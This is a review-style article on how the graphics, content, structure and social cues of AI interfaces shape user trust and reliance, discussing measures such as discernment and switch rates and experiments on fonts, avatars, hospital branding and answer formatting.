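# How the design of AI interfaces affects user trust: graphics, content, structure and social cues

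## What is trust in an AI system, and which parts of an interface affect it?

Trust in an AI system is a person's attitude that the system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Most users cannot inspect how a system arrives at an answer, and they often ask about subjects they know little about. So they judge the system in large part by its interface, including the screen layout, the wording of answers, the sources shown beside them, the speed at which text appears, and the assistant's name or voice. A cue is any feature from which users infer what the system is like or whether its output is right. Designers can raise or lower trust by changing these cues, without changing the model. Research on these effects in human-computer interaction builds on older work about trust between colleagues, in factory controllers and autopilots, and in online shops.

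Trusting automation too much or too little can cause problems. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

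### Attitude, willingness and behaviour

Lee and See define trust as an attitude. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, had defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. Lee and See preferred "attitude" because it separates trust from intention and use. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect intention and use, so a researcher who calls either of them "trust" will attribute the effects of these other factors to trust.

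The two definitions are more compatible than they seem. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) gives the example of a driver with a navigation system. The driver weighs her attitude (this system will probably get me to work on time) against the risk of doing without it, and this comparison produces a willingness to follow its route or to stay on her usual road. The comparison can go wrong even when the attitude is accurate. A driver may judge an outdated system correctly and still follow it into a traffic jam because she underrates her own knowledge of the roads.

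The distinction matters because researchers mostly haven't said which sense of trust they mean. Bach, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems*, examined 23 empirical studies and found that seven defined trust. Four used the definition of Mayer and colleagues, two used Lee and See's, and one used its own. Two experiments that both report an increase in trust may therefore have measured different things. If "trust" refers only to the attitude, an experimenter can at least find that a design changed how people feel about a system without changing how they use it.

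There is also some doubt whether ideas about trust between people apply to machines. Mayer and colleagues wrote about relationships in which the trusting person sees the other party as acting by choice. Automation has no intentions of its own, as Lee and See concede, but it carries those of its designers, and people start to attribute motives to it once it takes on human traits such as speech. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were handing it to an automatic controller, while others thought the same controller was a human operator. Trust was more closely linked to the decision to delegate among participants who knew they were dealing with a machine. Those who thought they were dealing with a person also delegated more when they believed that they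 themselves looked untrustworthy to others.

Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, regardless of how people feel about it. Mayer and colleagues divided a person's trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (wanting to do the other person good) and integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts). Lee and See's counterparts for machines are performance (how well the system does its job), process (whether its methods suit the task) and purpose (whether someone is using it as its designers intended). An interface can give users some information about all three by displaying the system's past accuracy, its intermediate results and a plain statement of its intended use.

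An interface can also fail to show information about an AI system, or show it badly. In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), Alarcon and Capiola distinguish the information a machine puts out from how users perceive it. Their example is an image classifier that has labelled a photograph as a civilian aeroplane, together with a technique that highlights the parts of the picture that led to the label. The highlights make sense when laid over the photograph but lose their context on a black background. The computation is the same in both cases, but they suggest that a viewer who sees the whole picture may understand it better.

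### A clerk who distrusts her tool

Suppose an insurance company requires a clerk to enter an AI tool's recommendations when she processes claims. She thinks little of the tool but complies. Her reliance on it, meaning how much she acts on its output, is high even though her trust is low. Mayer and colleagues described how controls and a lack of alternatives can similarly lead employees to cooperate without trust.

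Suppose also that the tool is right on 80 claims in every 100. That figure is part of its trustworthiness, whatever her opinion of the tool. One morning the tool cites a policy clause that she knows well, and she finds the message credible. Credibility is a judgement about how accurate and believable a particular message is, so a person can find a message credible even if they generally distrust its source. Acceptance is a willingness to adopt a system and keep using it. The company accepts the tool, but she would stop using it the day the rule lapsed.

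On the 20 claims where the tool is wrong, she still enters its recommendation. This is overreliance, following a system when it is wrong, but excessive trust is not the cause here, and an observer who counted only her errors would misread why she made them. People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust their automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. Alarcon and Capiola add that complacency, a positive feeling with little mental effort behind it, can also lead people to rely on a machine beyond its abilities.

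Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is. If the clerk's tool is good on car accidents and poor on flood damage, her trust should be high for the first and low for the second. A moderate level of trust on every claim would match the tool's average reliability, but she would trust it too little on car accidents and too much on flood damage. Lee and See call the ability to tell such cases apart specificity. A related idea, discernment, is the gap between how much people believe or accept right outputs and how much they believe or accept wrong ones.

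A cue is informative if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose the tool makes 100 recommendations, and marks 60 of the 80 right ones and 5 of the 20 wrong ones "high confidence". Then 92% of the marked recommendations are right, compared with 57% of the unmarked ones. A clerk free to choose could rely on the marked recommendations and check the rest. Suppose the company instead gives the tool an elegant new typeface. It appears on all 100 recommendations, 80% of which are still right. The typeface may make her trust the tool more, but it doesn't help her tell which 20 are wrong. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust."

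### Four families of design choice

Online shops posed a similar problem two decades ago. Buyers had to give money and personal details to merchants they had never met, on the basis of a web page. Wang, in *Trust in B2C E-Commerce Interface*, observes that because the sale takes place at a distance, through limited channels and an impersonal interface, buyers use trust as a shortcut through a situation too complex to work out in full. Wang and Emurian (2005), in *An overview of online trust*, collected design features that seemed to induce this trust from existing studies and sorted them into four groups: graphic design, structure design, content design and social-cue design. They intended the scheme for merchants who wanted their customers' trust, but dishonest merchants can use most of these features as easily as honest ones.

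Wang and Emurian then tested the framework in *Trust in E-Commerce* (2005), where 181 respondents looked at a mock shop that illustrated 14 of the features and rated those features. A factor analysis groups items whose ratings rise and fall together across respondents, on the assumption that the items in each group share an underlying factor. The framework had four families of features, but the ratings formed three groups, which were visual design, content and social cues. All 14 features fell into one of these groups, and structure did not form a group of its own. Respondents rated social cues as less important than the other two. Shoppers who had once been cheated by an online merchant gave lower trust ratings overall, so part of trust comes from the user's history, which a designer can't control.

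Social cues may matter more than these ratings suggest, because the respondents were reporting what they thought would sway them, which is weaker evidence than a change in their behavior. *Inducing Online Trust in E-Commerce* also reports interviews with a different group of users, who generally agreed that socially rich sites are important. In a 2018 dissertation, *The Influence of Website Design on Online Trust in Electronic Commerce*, 502 participants compared two websites in a fictitious purchase. Visual design, content and social cues each had a statistically significant effect on trust, though this does not show how large the effects were. Trust in turn helped to explain the participants' intention to buy.

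The framework predates today's AI systems, which differ fundamentally from a 2005 online shop in that they write new text for each user instead of displaying text someone wrote in advance. Much of the content and social manner therefore comes from the model's training rather than from interface designers. The four families still work well enough for classifying design choices.

| Family | What it contains in an AI interface | A typical choice |
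|---|---|---|
| Graphics | Typeface, colour, layout, icons, images, charts | A chart or a paragraph |
| Content | Explanations, sources, stated confidence, warnings, reasoning traces (the step-by-step text a model produces before its answer) | A confidence figure or none |
| Structure | Dialogue or page, order and timing, merged answers (one text composed from several sources, in place of a list of links) | The AI's answer before or after the user's own attempt |
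| Social cues | Faces, names, voices, the word "I", warmth, agreement with the user | A human name or a product name |

These families overlap. A pause before an answer is a matter of timing, but a user may take it as a sign of thought. Dialogue is a structure that also creates social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. An experiment that compares a chatbot with a web page therefore changes two families at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused the result. Structure deserves a separate place here, despite the shoppers' ratings, because a merged answer changes what users can compare and may hide disagreements between sources.

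Research on AI has not covered the families of interface features evenly. Bach and colleagues reviewed studies published between 2011 and 2021. In the studies of chatbots and other virtual agents, the features that raised trust were largely social, such as smiling, showing interest in the user and a lower vocal pitch. For algorithms that make predictions, the features that affected trust were largely content: explanations, information about reliability and figures on the model's performance.

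### Why cues work

Many cues that affect trust have no obvious connection with how good a system is. Lee and See cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on cues such as response speed, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. In their account, people can come to trust a system by reasoning from evidence, by placing it in a familiar category and trusting it as they trust others of its kind, or by going on feeling, which influences reasoning more than the reverse. Four theories from psychology and communication research explain this in more detail, and they make different predictions about, for instance, a doctor who asks a chatbot for the right dose of a drug.

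The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, distinguishes two routes by which a message persuades. On the central route, people weigh the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on simple cues, such as an expert's name, an attractive source or the length of a text. Which route dominates depends on how motivated and able people are to evaluate the message. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a drug for a waiting patient has the motivation and the training to judge the answer, so the doctor should attend to its reasons and give little weight to the chatbot's typeface or name. A user who is tired, hurried or without medical knowledge should rely more on appearances. The users most open to surface cues would then be the least able to catch a mistake, which is a problem for designers. The model also predicts that trust formed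 on the peripheral route is weaker and gives way more easily to later evidence. The model is hard to test because the same feature can work on either route. For example, a journal citation may be a sign of quality to a user who only glances at it but evidence to one who opens the article. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand which role a feature plays, or almost any result will fit the model.

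Processing fluency is how easily the mind takes something in. People tend to read that ease as a sign that a statement is familiar, pleasant or true, even without any beliefs about typefaces or thought about the source. Under this theory, legible print, strong contrast, plain wording and repetition would raise belief in wrong answers as much as in right ones, even for a doctor who is paying attention. She would discount how easy or hard the text feels if she noticed the cause, such as conspicuously poor print. This is a concern for AI because a language model can phrase a wrong dose as smoothly as a correct one.

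S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher, proposed in 2008 that features of an interface bring rules of thumb to mind. He grouped the features under modality (text, sound or picture), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. One rule is the machine heuristic, the idea that machines are accurate and free of bias. Another is that pictures are harder to fake than words. In his account, a cue works only if it brings to mind a rule the user already holds, so the same label can raise one person's trust and lower another's. "Generated by AI" might reassure a doctor who thinks machines are accurate and put off a colleague who thinks they are prone to factual errors. Researchers who report only the average effect of such a label could miss both reactions, because the two could cancel out.

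According to the "computers are social actors" thesis, people apply social rules to computers without thinking, as long as the machine uses words, responds to them and does a job that people usually do. The thesis goes back to experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues in the 1990s. People apply these rules even though they agree that a computer has no feelings or intentions. Users should therefore like a machine that flatters them, return its favours and prefer one that resembles them, even if it has no face on the screen. Lee and See report that dominant people tended to like software that told them "You should definitely do this", while submissive people tended to prefer "Perhaps you should do this". The doctor's medical expertise does not particularly protect her, because she can respond socially without using her judgement of the dose. Researchers who repeated early experiments some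 thirty years later found that people no longer treated desktop computers this way, so it is disputed how far the thesis still holds. If it does hold, another possible reason the 181 shoppers gave social cues low marks is that they responded to the cues without noticing and so understated their influence in the survey.

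## How can one tell whether a design has improved trust or only raised it?

A design improves trust when it brings people's trust closer to what the system deserves. To test this, an experimenter needs to know which of the system's answers were right and compare how people treated the right and wrong ones. Many common measures do not include this comparison.

### Asking people

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. The one they use most often for AI was published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000 for automation in general. It has 12 statements, seven expressing trust ("the system is dependable") and five expressing distrust. Many researchers reverse the distrust scores and average all 12 into one number. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and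 rated them. Trust and distrust formed two separate factors rather than opposite ends of one scale, so a person can feel a good deal of both. If a warning makes people more wary of a system they still think highly of, the averaged score will show only a slight fall in trust.

Credibility ratings measure how accurate or believable participants find a particular answer. If some of the answers are false, the experimenter can measure discernment by subtracting the average rating of the false answers from that of the true ones. If all the answers are true, the experiment can't show whether the design would also have made false ones more believable.

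People's stated trust only partly predicts their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Among dermatologists, according to *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained about 6% of the variation in reliance. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave people an aid for identifying colours whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's use of the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ. Conversely, users of *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that links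 an AI's claims to evidence in research papers, reported less trust but did not rely on the AI significantly less. Other experiments have found a close match between ratings and behaviour, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes, so the size of the gap is hard to predict.

The questionnaires can be accurate despite these gaps. The insurance clerk who has to enter her tool's recommendations would score low on trust and high on reliance, and both scores would be correct. But a researcher who wants to know how a design affects people's decisions has to observe those decisions.

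### Two interfaces to the same AI

The simplest measure of behaviour is agreement, the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's advice. For example, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Users of interface A accept 72 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Interface B presents the same answers more persuasively, and its users accept 78 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Users who reject an answer give the opposite one, which is correct only when the AI was wrong.

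Acceptance rises from 80 answers under A to 96 under B, but correct decisions fall from 84 to 80, so a company that looked only at agreement would choose the design that leads to worse decisions. B's users accept six more right answers than A's (78 against 72) but reject ten fewer wrong ones (2 against 12). They now do exactly as well as someone who accepts everything unread. The damage is clearest in discernment, the gap between the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong ones accepted. A's users accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 50 percentage points, while the gap for B's users is 7.5 points.

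Counting correct decisions is safer, but it can also mislead. Suppose interface C's users accept all 80 right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. They make 90 correct decisions, six more than A's users, yet the gap is still 50 points (100% against 50%). They do better because they follow the AI more often and it is usually right, not because they are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the AI were wrong more than half the time, the same shift would lower their accuracy.

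### Switching and holding firm

Agreement with the AI can also overstate reliance, because it includes cases where people would have given the same answer without it. To avoid this, researchers have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then decide whether to change their answer. They can then calculate the switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer when it differs from their own.

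Switching to the AI's answer is good in some cases and bad in others, so researchers also use two ratios that separate these cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switched when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. A person with perfect judgement would score 100% on both.

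To apply the ratios to interfaces A and B, suppose that users working alone would correctly answer 60 of the 80 questions that the AI gets right and 14 of the 20 that it gets wrong, or 74 of the 100 in total. Suppose also that they never change an answer when the AI agrees with it.

| Measure | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 96% |
| Discernment | 50 points | 7.5 points |
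| Switched when wrong and the AI was right | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Held firm when right and the AI was wrong | 12 of 14 (86%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 80 |

An experimenter who compared B only with people working alone would report an improvement, from 74 correct decisions to 80.

In practice, designs often raise one of the two ratios and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were more likely to switch to correct advice when explanations included examples than when they were based on features of the case, but they were also more likely to give up a correct answer of their own. The dermatologists who trusted their system more showed the same pattern.

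*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment that used most of these measures. Its 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice, and four others could also explore explanations of it. Agreement with the AI was 74% in the first group and between 85% and 89% in the others. Participants who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 57% of the time without explanations, but only 11% to 29% of the time with them. The groups with explanations switched to correct advice somewhat more often, but the difference was significant for only one of them. Accuracy did not differ significantly, and neither did questionnaire scores for trust and the system's reliability, although participants with explanations rated the system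 as easier to understand and predict. The explanations would have looked successful if only agreement had been measured, and the trust scale alone would not have shown the large change in behaviour.

Both ratios score a decision by how it turned out, which can be unfair. A person who knows nothing about loans and accepts advice that is usually right has decided sensibly, even when the advice turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks whichever answer, the person's or the AI's, is more likely to be right. It divides people's shortfall into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong cases. The paper also reanalyses an experiment by Bansal and colleagues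 in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this caused little of their loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions. Making them more sceptical in general would therefore have helped little, because they lacked a way to tell which questions to follow it on.

This scheme is harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a long conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects advice. An answer may be partly right, and a question about a career or a relationship may have no right answer. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text ends up in the user's own writing, recording whether users open the sources, and checking later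 whether people achieved what they wanted. They also propose controlled studies with planted errors. These studies come closest to measuring discernment, because the experimenter knows which errors the user should have caught.

### When a cue should change someone's mind

An experimenter can also assess a cue without any users, by counting how often it appears with right and wrong answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the amount by which the cue should change a person's belief that an answer is right:

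posterior odds = prior odds × P(cue given right) ÷ P(cue given wrong)

The prior odds are the odds that the answer is right before the person sees the cue, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. An AI that is right 80% of the time starts at odds of 4 to 1. If a cue appears with 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the ratio is 2, so seeing the cue raises the odds to 8 to 1 and the probability from 80% to about 89%. The "high confidence" mark on the insurance clerk's tool has a ratio of 3. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the answer is right, a ratio below 1 lowers them, as a well-placed warning does, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

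If a cue appears on every answer, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The cue shouldn't change how much someone trusts an answer if they already know how accurate the AI is. The clerk's new typeface was such a cue, as is an assistant's name or an unchanging greeting. A fixed notice that the AI is right 80% of the time can still inform someone who thought the figure was 60%, but it doesn't help her decide which answers to doubt.

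Even an informative cue may leave decisions unchanged. In the example with a ratio of 2, an answer without the cue still has about a 70% chance of being right, so a user who has no other information and cannot check the answer should accept it. The cue becomes useful when she has time to check some answers or has her own opinion to weigh against the AI's. If she has neither, rejecting an answer with a warning would be the better choice only if the warning were more than four times as common on wrong answers as on right ones.

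People do not always respond to cues in proportion to this ratio. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that had assessed the photographs and the technical specifications separately before giving an overall verdict. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers selected the cars so that the verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Agreement therefore had a ratio of exactly 1 and gave no indication of whether the verdict was right, but participants still treated it as confirmation. Showing the assessments made almost no difference when they disagreed, but when they agreed it raised acceptance of right verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong ones from 62.5% to 75.0%. Accuracy on the cars where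 they agreed rose by 3.8 points, although the gap in acceptance between right and wrong verdicts narrowed slightly, much as it would if participants had become more willing to accept verdicts in general.

The participants' mistake is understandable. Agreement between two sources is often a good sign in ordinary life, and participants got no feedback to show them that it meant nothing here. It was also easy to overlook that both assessments came from the same model and could share its errors. Still, even the group that saw both assessments and written explanations, the most information any group had, made only 66.9% of its decisions correctly, compared with the 75% it would have reached by accepting every verdict.

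### What researchers have measured

Few experiments on trust in AI provide the data for these tests. In *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) screened 1,565 articles from January 2023 to June 2025 and kept 33 that tested how a design factor affects trust. Of these, 24 relied on self-report alone, and only seven recorded any behaviour. Twelve did not define trust, compared with most of the older studies that Bach and colleagues reviewed, but the share using self-report alone was about 70% in both reviews.

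The studies also concentrate on a few kinds of design. Twenty of the 33 dealt with explainability and five with human-like features. Only two dealt with the form of the interface, comparing text with speech and with embodied agents. Those two averaged 18 participants, and they shared four authors, so they hardly count as independent evidence.

The search probably exaggerated both imbalances, since its terms included "trust questionnaire", "trust scale" and "explainable AI". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for terms such as "over-reliance" instead and found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Thirteen of them measured overreliance and ten measured how often people switched to correct advice. However, much of the behavioural evidence comes from experiments on decision support, where researchers varied features such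 as explanations or second opinions and seldom changed the look or manner of the interface.

When researchers report that a layout or a face "increases trust", they therefore usually mean that people gave the system higher ratings, often after a single session with a simulated AI. Such ratings are reasonable evidence of whether people like a system and might adopt it, but weak evidence of whether they will catch its mistakes. An experiment in which the AI is never wrong provides no evidence of whether people catch mistakes, and it would show interface B beating interface A by 78 to 72.

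## Do typeface, layout and other graphics change how far an AI is trusted?

Graphics can change how people feel about an AI system, but there is only weak evidence that they change what people believe. The largest experiment to compare page designs, with about 600 participants, found almost no effect on credibility. Most studies that did find an effect had few participants or changed several features at once. There is better evidence on text formatting, such as bullet points and bold type, which seems to affect which answers people prefer, though people can prefer an answer without believing it.

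Clear type may make an AI's answer seem truer because it is easier to read, which psychologists call processing fluency. A hospital logo, or a page that looks like a printed book, may also make people trust a new program because they already trust hospitals and books. Users may also assume that a company that laid out its pages carefully built its model carefully.

A polished interface is some evidence of a careful firm when polish is expensive, because a careless firm is less likely to pay for it, but polish is now cheap. In *Design Framework for Trustworthy User Interfaces* (Pääkkönen, 2026), an AI design tool built two prototypes of a banking app, neither belonging to a real bank. One followed a checklist of features meant to create trust, and ten participants, in two groups, rated it higher on most measures.

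### Typefaces chosen for warmth

AI companies choose typefaces partly for how they make people feel. OpenAI's *Design Guidelines* describe the company's typeface, OpenAI Sans, as a balance between "technological precision and humanistic warmth". According to Wallpaper's *OpenAI has undergone its first ever rebrand*, the designers had to make the company look "more organic and more human" without making it look less authoritative, and the new look extends to ChatGPT. OpenAI's design director, Shannon Jager, says in Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI's rebrand tries to tap into the emotional side of AI* that type is the first thing people encounter when they use an AI.

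Anthropic and Perplexity have instead turned to serif typefaces, whose letters have small strokes at their ends. Creative Bloq's *Why AI brands are obsessed with serif fonts* reports that Anthropic's assistant, Claude, uses them in both its interface and its advertising. In WIRED's *AI Has Come for Serif Fonts* (2026), the design professor Ali Qadeer suggests that Claude's serifs and brownish background imitate a book page, and that people associate print with trust. OpenAI Sans has no serifs, yet it is meant to convey much the same warmth. These are designers' opinions and don't show how users respond. The association with trust may also fade, since WIRED reports that some people now see serifs as a sign of AI and find them generic.

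### What experiments on websites found

Research on ordinary websites and software is older and has produced plenty of advice. Zieglmeier and Lehene (2021), in *Designing Trustworthy User Interfaces*, reviewed about 200 works and recommended readable type, consistent colours, little clutter or animation, and badges or brand images that suggest a code of ethics. They also recommended telling users about security measures such as encryption, which makes people feel safer without changing how the software works. They then showed 12 people an interface that followed their advice, followed by one that ignored it. The interface that followed the advice did better, but everyone saw it first, and the two differed in so many ways that the test can't show whether the type or the colours mattered.

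A larger experiment tested colour separately from other features. In *Influences of Medical Crowdfunding Website Design Features on Trust*, Zhang, Hu and Xiao (2021) showed 320 students at a Chinese university a page asking for donations towards a patient's medical bills. The page had eight versions, combining high or low informativeness, warm or cool colours, and social cues or none. Students rated their cognition-based trust, which rests on beliefs about ability and character, and their affect-based trust, which is an emotional bond.

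The table gives the F statistic for each feature, which compares differences in trust between versions with differences among people who saw the same version. The percentages are F / (F + 311), where 311 is the residual degrees of freedom. Each is roughly the share of the variation in trust that the feature accounts for, once the effects of the other features are set aside.

| Feature | Cognition-based trust | Affect-based trust |
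|---|---|---|
| More information | F = 49.8 (14%) | F = 16.1 (5%) |
| Social cues | F = 38.2 (11%) | F = 23.3 (7%) |
| Warm colours | F = 1.7 (0.5%, not significant) | F = 17.1 (5%) |

Warm colours increased students' affect-based trust (how much trust they felt) but not their cognition-based trust (how reliable they thought the page was), while information increased both. Cognition-based trust was also the stronger predictor of students' intention to donate (standardised coefficient 0.53, against 0.34 for affect-based trust). Colour might matter even less for a chatbot that answers questions about drug doses, since giving to charity depends more on feeling. The experiment did not vary whether the appeal was genuine, so it can't show whether warm colours would have helped a fraudulent appeal just as much.

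A similar result holds for AI influencers, computer-generated characters that promote products on social media. *Color effects on AI influencers' product recommendations* analysed 6,132 pictures that ten of them posted on Instagram. Pictures in warmer colours drew more favourable responses, and two further experiments traced this to perceived warmth and emotional trust.

### Fonts and icons in a chatbot

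*Exploring the Influence of User Interface on User Trust in Generative AI* (Ahmadianmanzary and Ouhbi, 2025) tested fonts and avatars in copies of ChatGPT's interface. In this Wizard of Oz study, the copies looked like working programs, but a hidden person passed each question to ChatGPT and returned its answer. Nine master's students asked three such tools, and ChatGPT itself, about an unfamiliar country or culture. Tool 1 had a friendly, human-like avatar and a plain font. Tool 2 had a mechanical-looking icon and a robotic font. Tool 3 had a blue icon with the letters "AI" and the same plain font as Tool 1.

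Technical problems left usable data from seven participants. Five of them named Tool 2 as the least trustworthy, and some complained about its font or logo. But on a 1 to 5 scale, Tool 2 averaged 3.9 for "I find this tool trustworthy", the same as Tool 3 and slightly above Tool 1 at 3.7. Its interface scored lowest for inspiring confidence, at 3.0, compared with 3.4 for Tool 1 and 3.6 for Tool 3. When asked to pick the least trustworthy tool, participants may have chosen the one whose look they disliked, even though they trusted it about as much as the others.

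Ahmadianmanzary and Ouhbi conclude that avatars were the most influential element, but their study's design can't support this. Tool 2 differed from the others in both font and icon, so either could explain its scores. Tools 1 and 3, which differed only in the avatar, received similar ratings. The tools' answers also varied, and one participant marked Tool 2 down because it left Iran off a list of countries to visit. Chance is hard to rule out too, because if each of the seven participants had picked one of the three tools at random, some tool would have received at least five votes about 14% of the time. A study this small can still show what people notice and how they explain their choices. For instance, six of the seven put ChatGPT among the most trustworthy tools, and three of them mentioned its fame or its number of users, so a well-known name may matter more than any font.

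In the master's thesis *When do users trust AI?*, Hassan (2025) gave each of 60 participants a chatbot with a friendly or formal tone and an enhanced or minimal visual design. Willingness to use the chatbot again averaged 4.85 for the friendly, enhanced version and 3.25 for the formal, minimal one, but these versions differed in tone as well as graphics, so the gap can't be attributed to graphics alone. Hassan also reports that friendliness helped more when the visual design was richer, and that a formal tone seemed colder in a plain interface. This finding needs to be replicated, since only about 15 people used each of the four versions.

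*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) tested borrowed authority more directly. About 600 participants read passages written by people and by a language model, presented in one of three settings: ChatGPT's interface, a Wikipedia page or plain text. They rated the passages for competence, trustworthiness, clarity and engagement, and the setting made no substantial difference to any of these ratings. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely. A smaller effect remains possible, as does one that builds up over months of use. ChatGPT was also less than a year old at the time, and people's associations with its interface may have changed since.

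### A nurse's uniform on the screen

Hospitals have more authority to lend than most institutions. Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, built a talking avatar for a Dutch hospital, dressed it in the hospital's nursing uniform and placed it in front of a hospital background with a logo on the wall. A language model answered questions using the hospital's own brochures. The researchers showed two videos of the avatar, each little more than a minute long, to 165 people over 40 in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Viewers then rated how much five elements contributed to their trust, on a scale from 0 to 6:

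| Element | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Answers shown as text on the screen | 4.42 |
| Hospital background | 4.01 |
| Information from hospital brochures | 3.89 |
| Hospital logo | 3.52 |
| Nursing uniform | 3.43 |

All five averages are above the midpoint of 3, which Boumans and colleagues took to confirm that the elements increase trust. The sample is large enough to make the averages fairly precise, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way for the uniform. But every viewer saw all five elements, so there is no group without the uniform to compare with. The ratings measure what people believe influenced them. Viewers might have trusted the avatar just as much in a plain shirt, or the uniform might have influenced them more than they realised, as social cues may have influenced the shoppers who gave those cues low marks.

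The order of the ratings is still informative. On-screen text came first, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, the speech was not always easy to hear. The uniform came last, although it had taken many attempts to produce. A hospital short of money would do better to start with legible captions, which at least help patients understand the answer. (Whether avatars as such raise trust is a separate matter, which depends on evidence about faces and voices.)

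### What the look of commercial assistants can show

*Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (Kereopa-Yorke, 2025) examines commercial products without asking users about them. It compares the earliest public interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok with those of March 2025, and draws some examples from other assistants. In Kereopa-Yorke's interpretation, Claude's sparse design conveys competence, Meta AI's glowing circle suggests an independent intelligence, and Copilot gains credibility from its links to other Microsoft products. Warnings have also become less prominent. ChatGPT's opening screen in 2022 had a column headed "Limitations", while Grok in 2025 had one line of small text under the input box.

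Three people coded the interfaces independently and agreed closely, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The study is therefore a reasonable record of what was on the screen, including the shrinking warnings, but it can't show that any user trusted Claude more because of its white space. Its interpretations are also hard to prove wrong, since it treats both restraint and a glowing animation as signs of authority.

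Interpreting an interface's design can mislead, as with the typing effect in AI assistants. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) reports that designers commonly match the speed at which text appears to the speed at which the model generates it, to make the wait feel shorter. Kereopa-Yorke, by contrast, writes that assistants finish an answer before the typing effect begins, so the effect only imitates thought. The 2025 paper also tested different text speeds on people who imagined they were writing with AI tools. They found the medium speed, 600 words a minute, the most comfortable to read, and they rated the text highest at that speed. Animation can therefore affect how good an answer seems, even when it wasn't designed to deceive.

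### Bullet points and bold type

Formatting differs from a logo or a typeface because it can vary from one answer to the next. The model usually chooses it, writing in Markdown, a simple code that the interface turns into headings, lists and bold type. Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2024 its operators at LMSYS began to separate style from substance in these votes. They used a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each AI's strength from its wins and losses, and added terms for style. In simplified form:

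P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + w × style difference))

The style difference covers length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The votes determine the weight w. If two models are equally strong and the style term favours A by 0.4, A should win about 60% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), report that formatting and length significantly affect how good a model seems, and they extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, Markdown and loading time.

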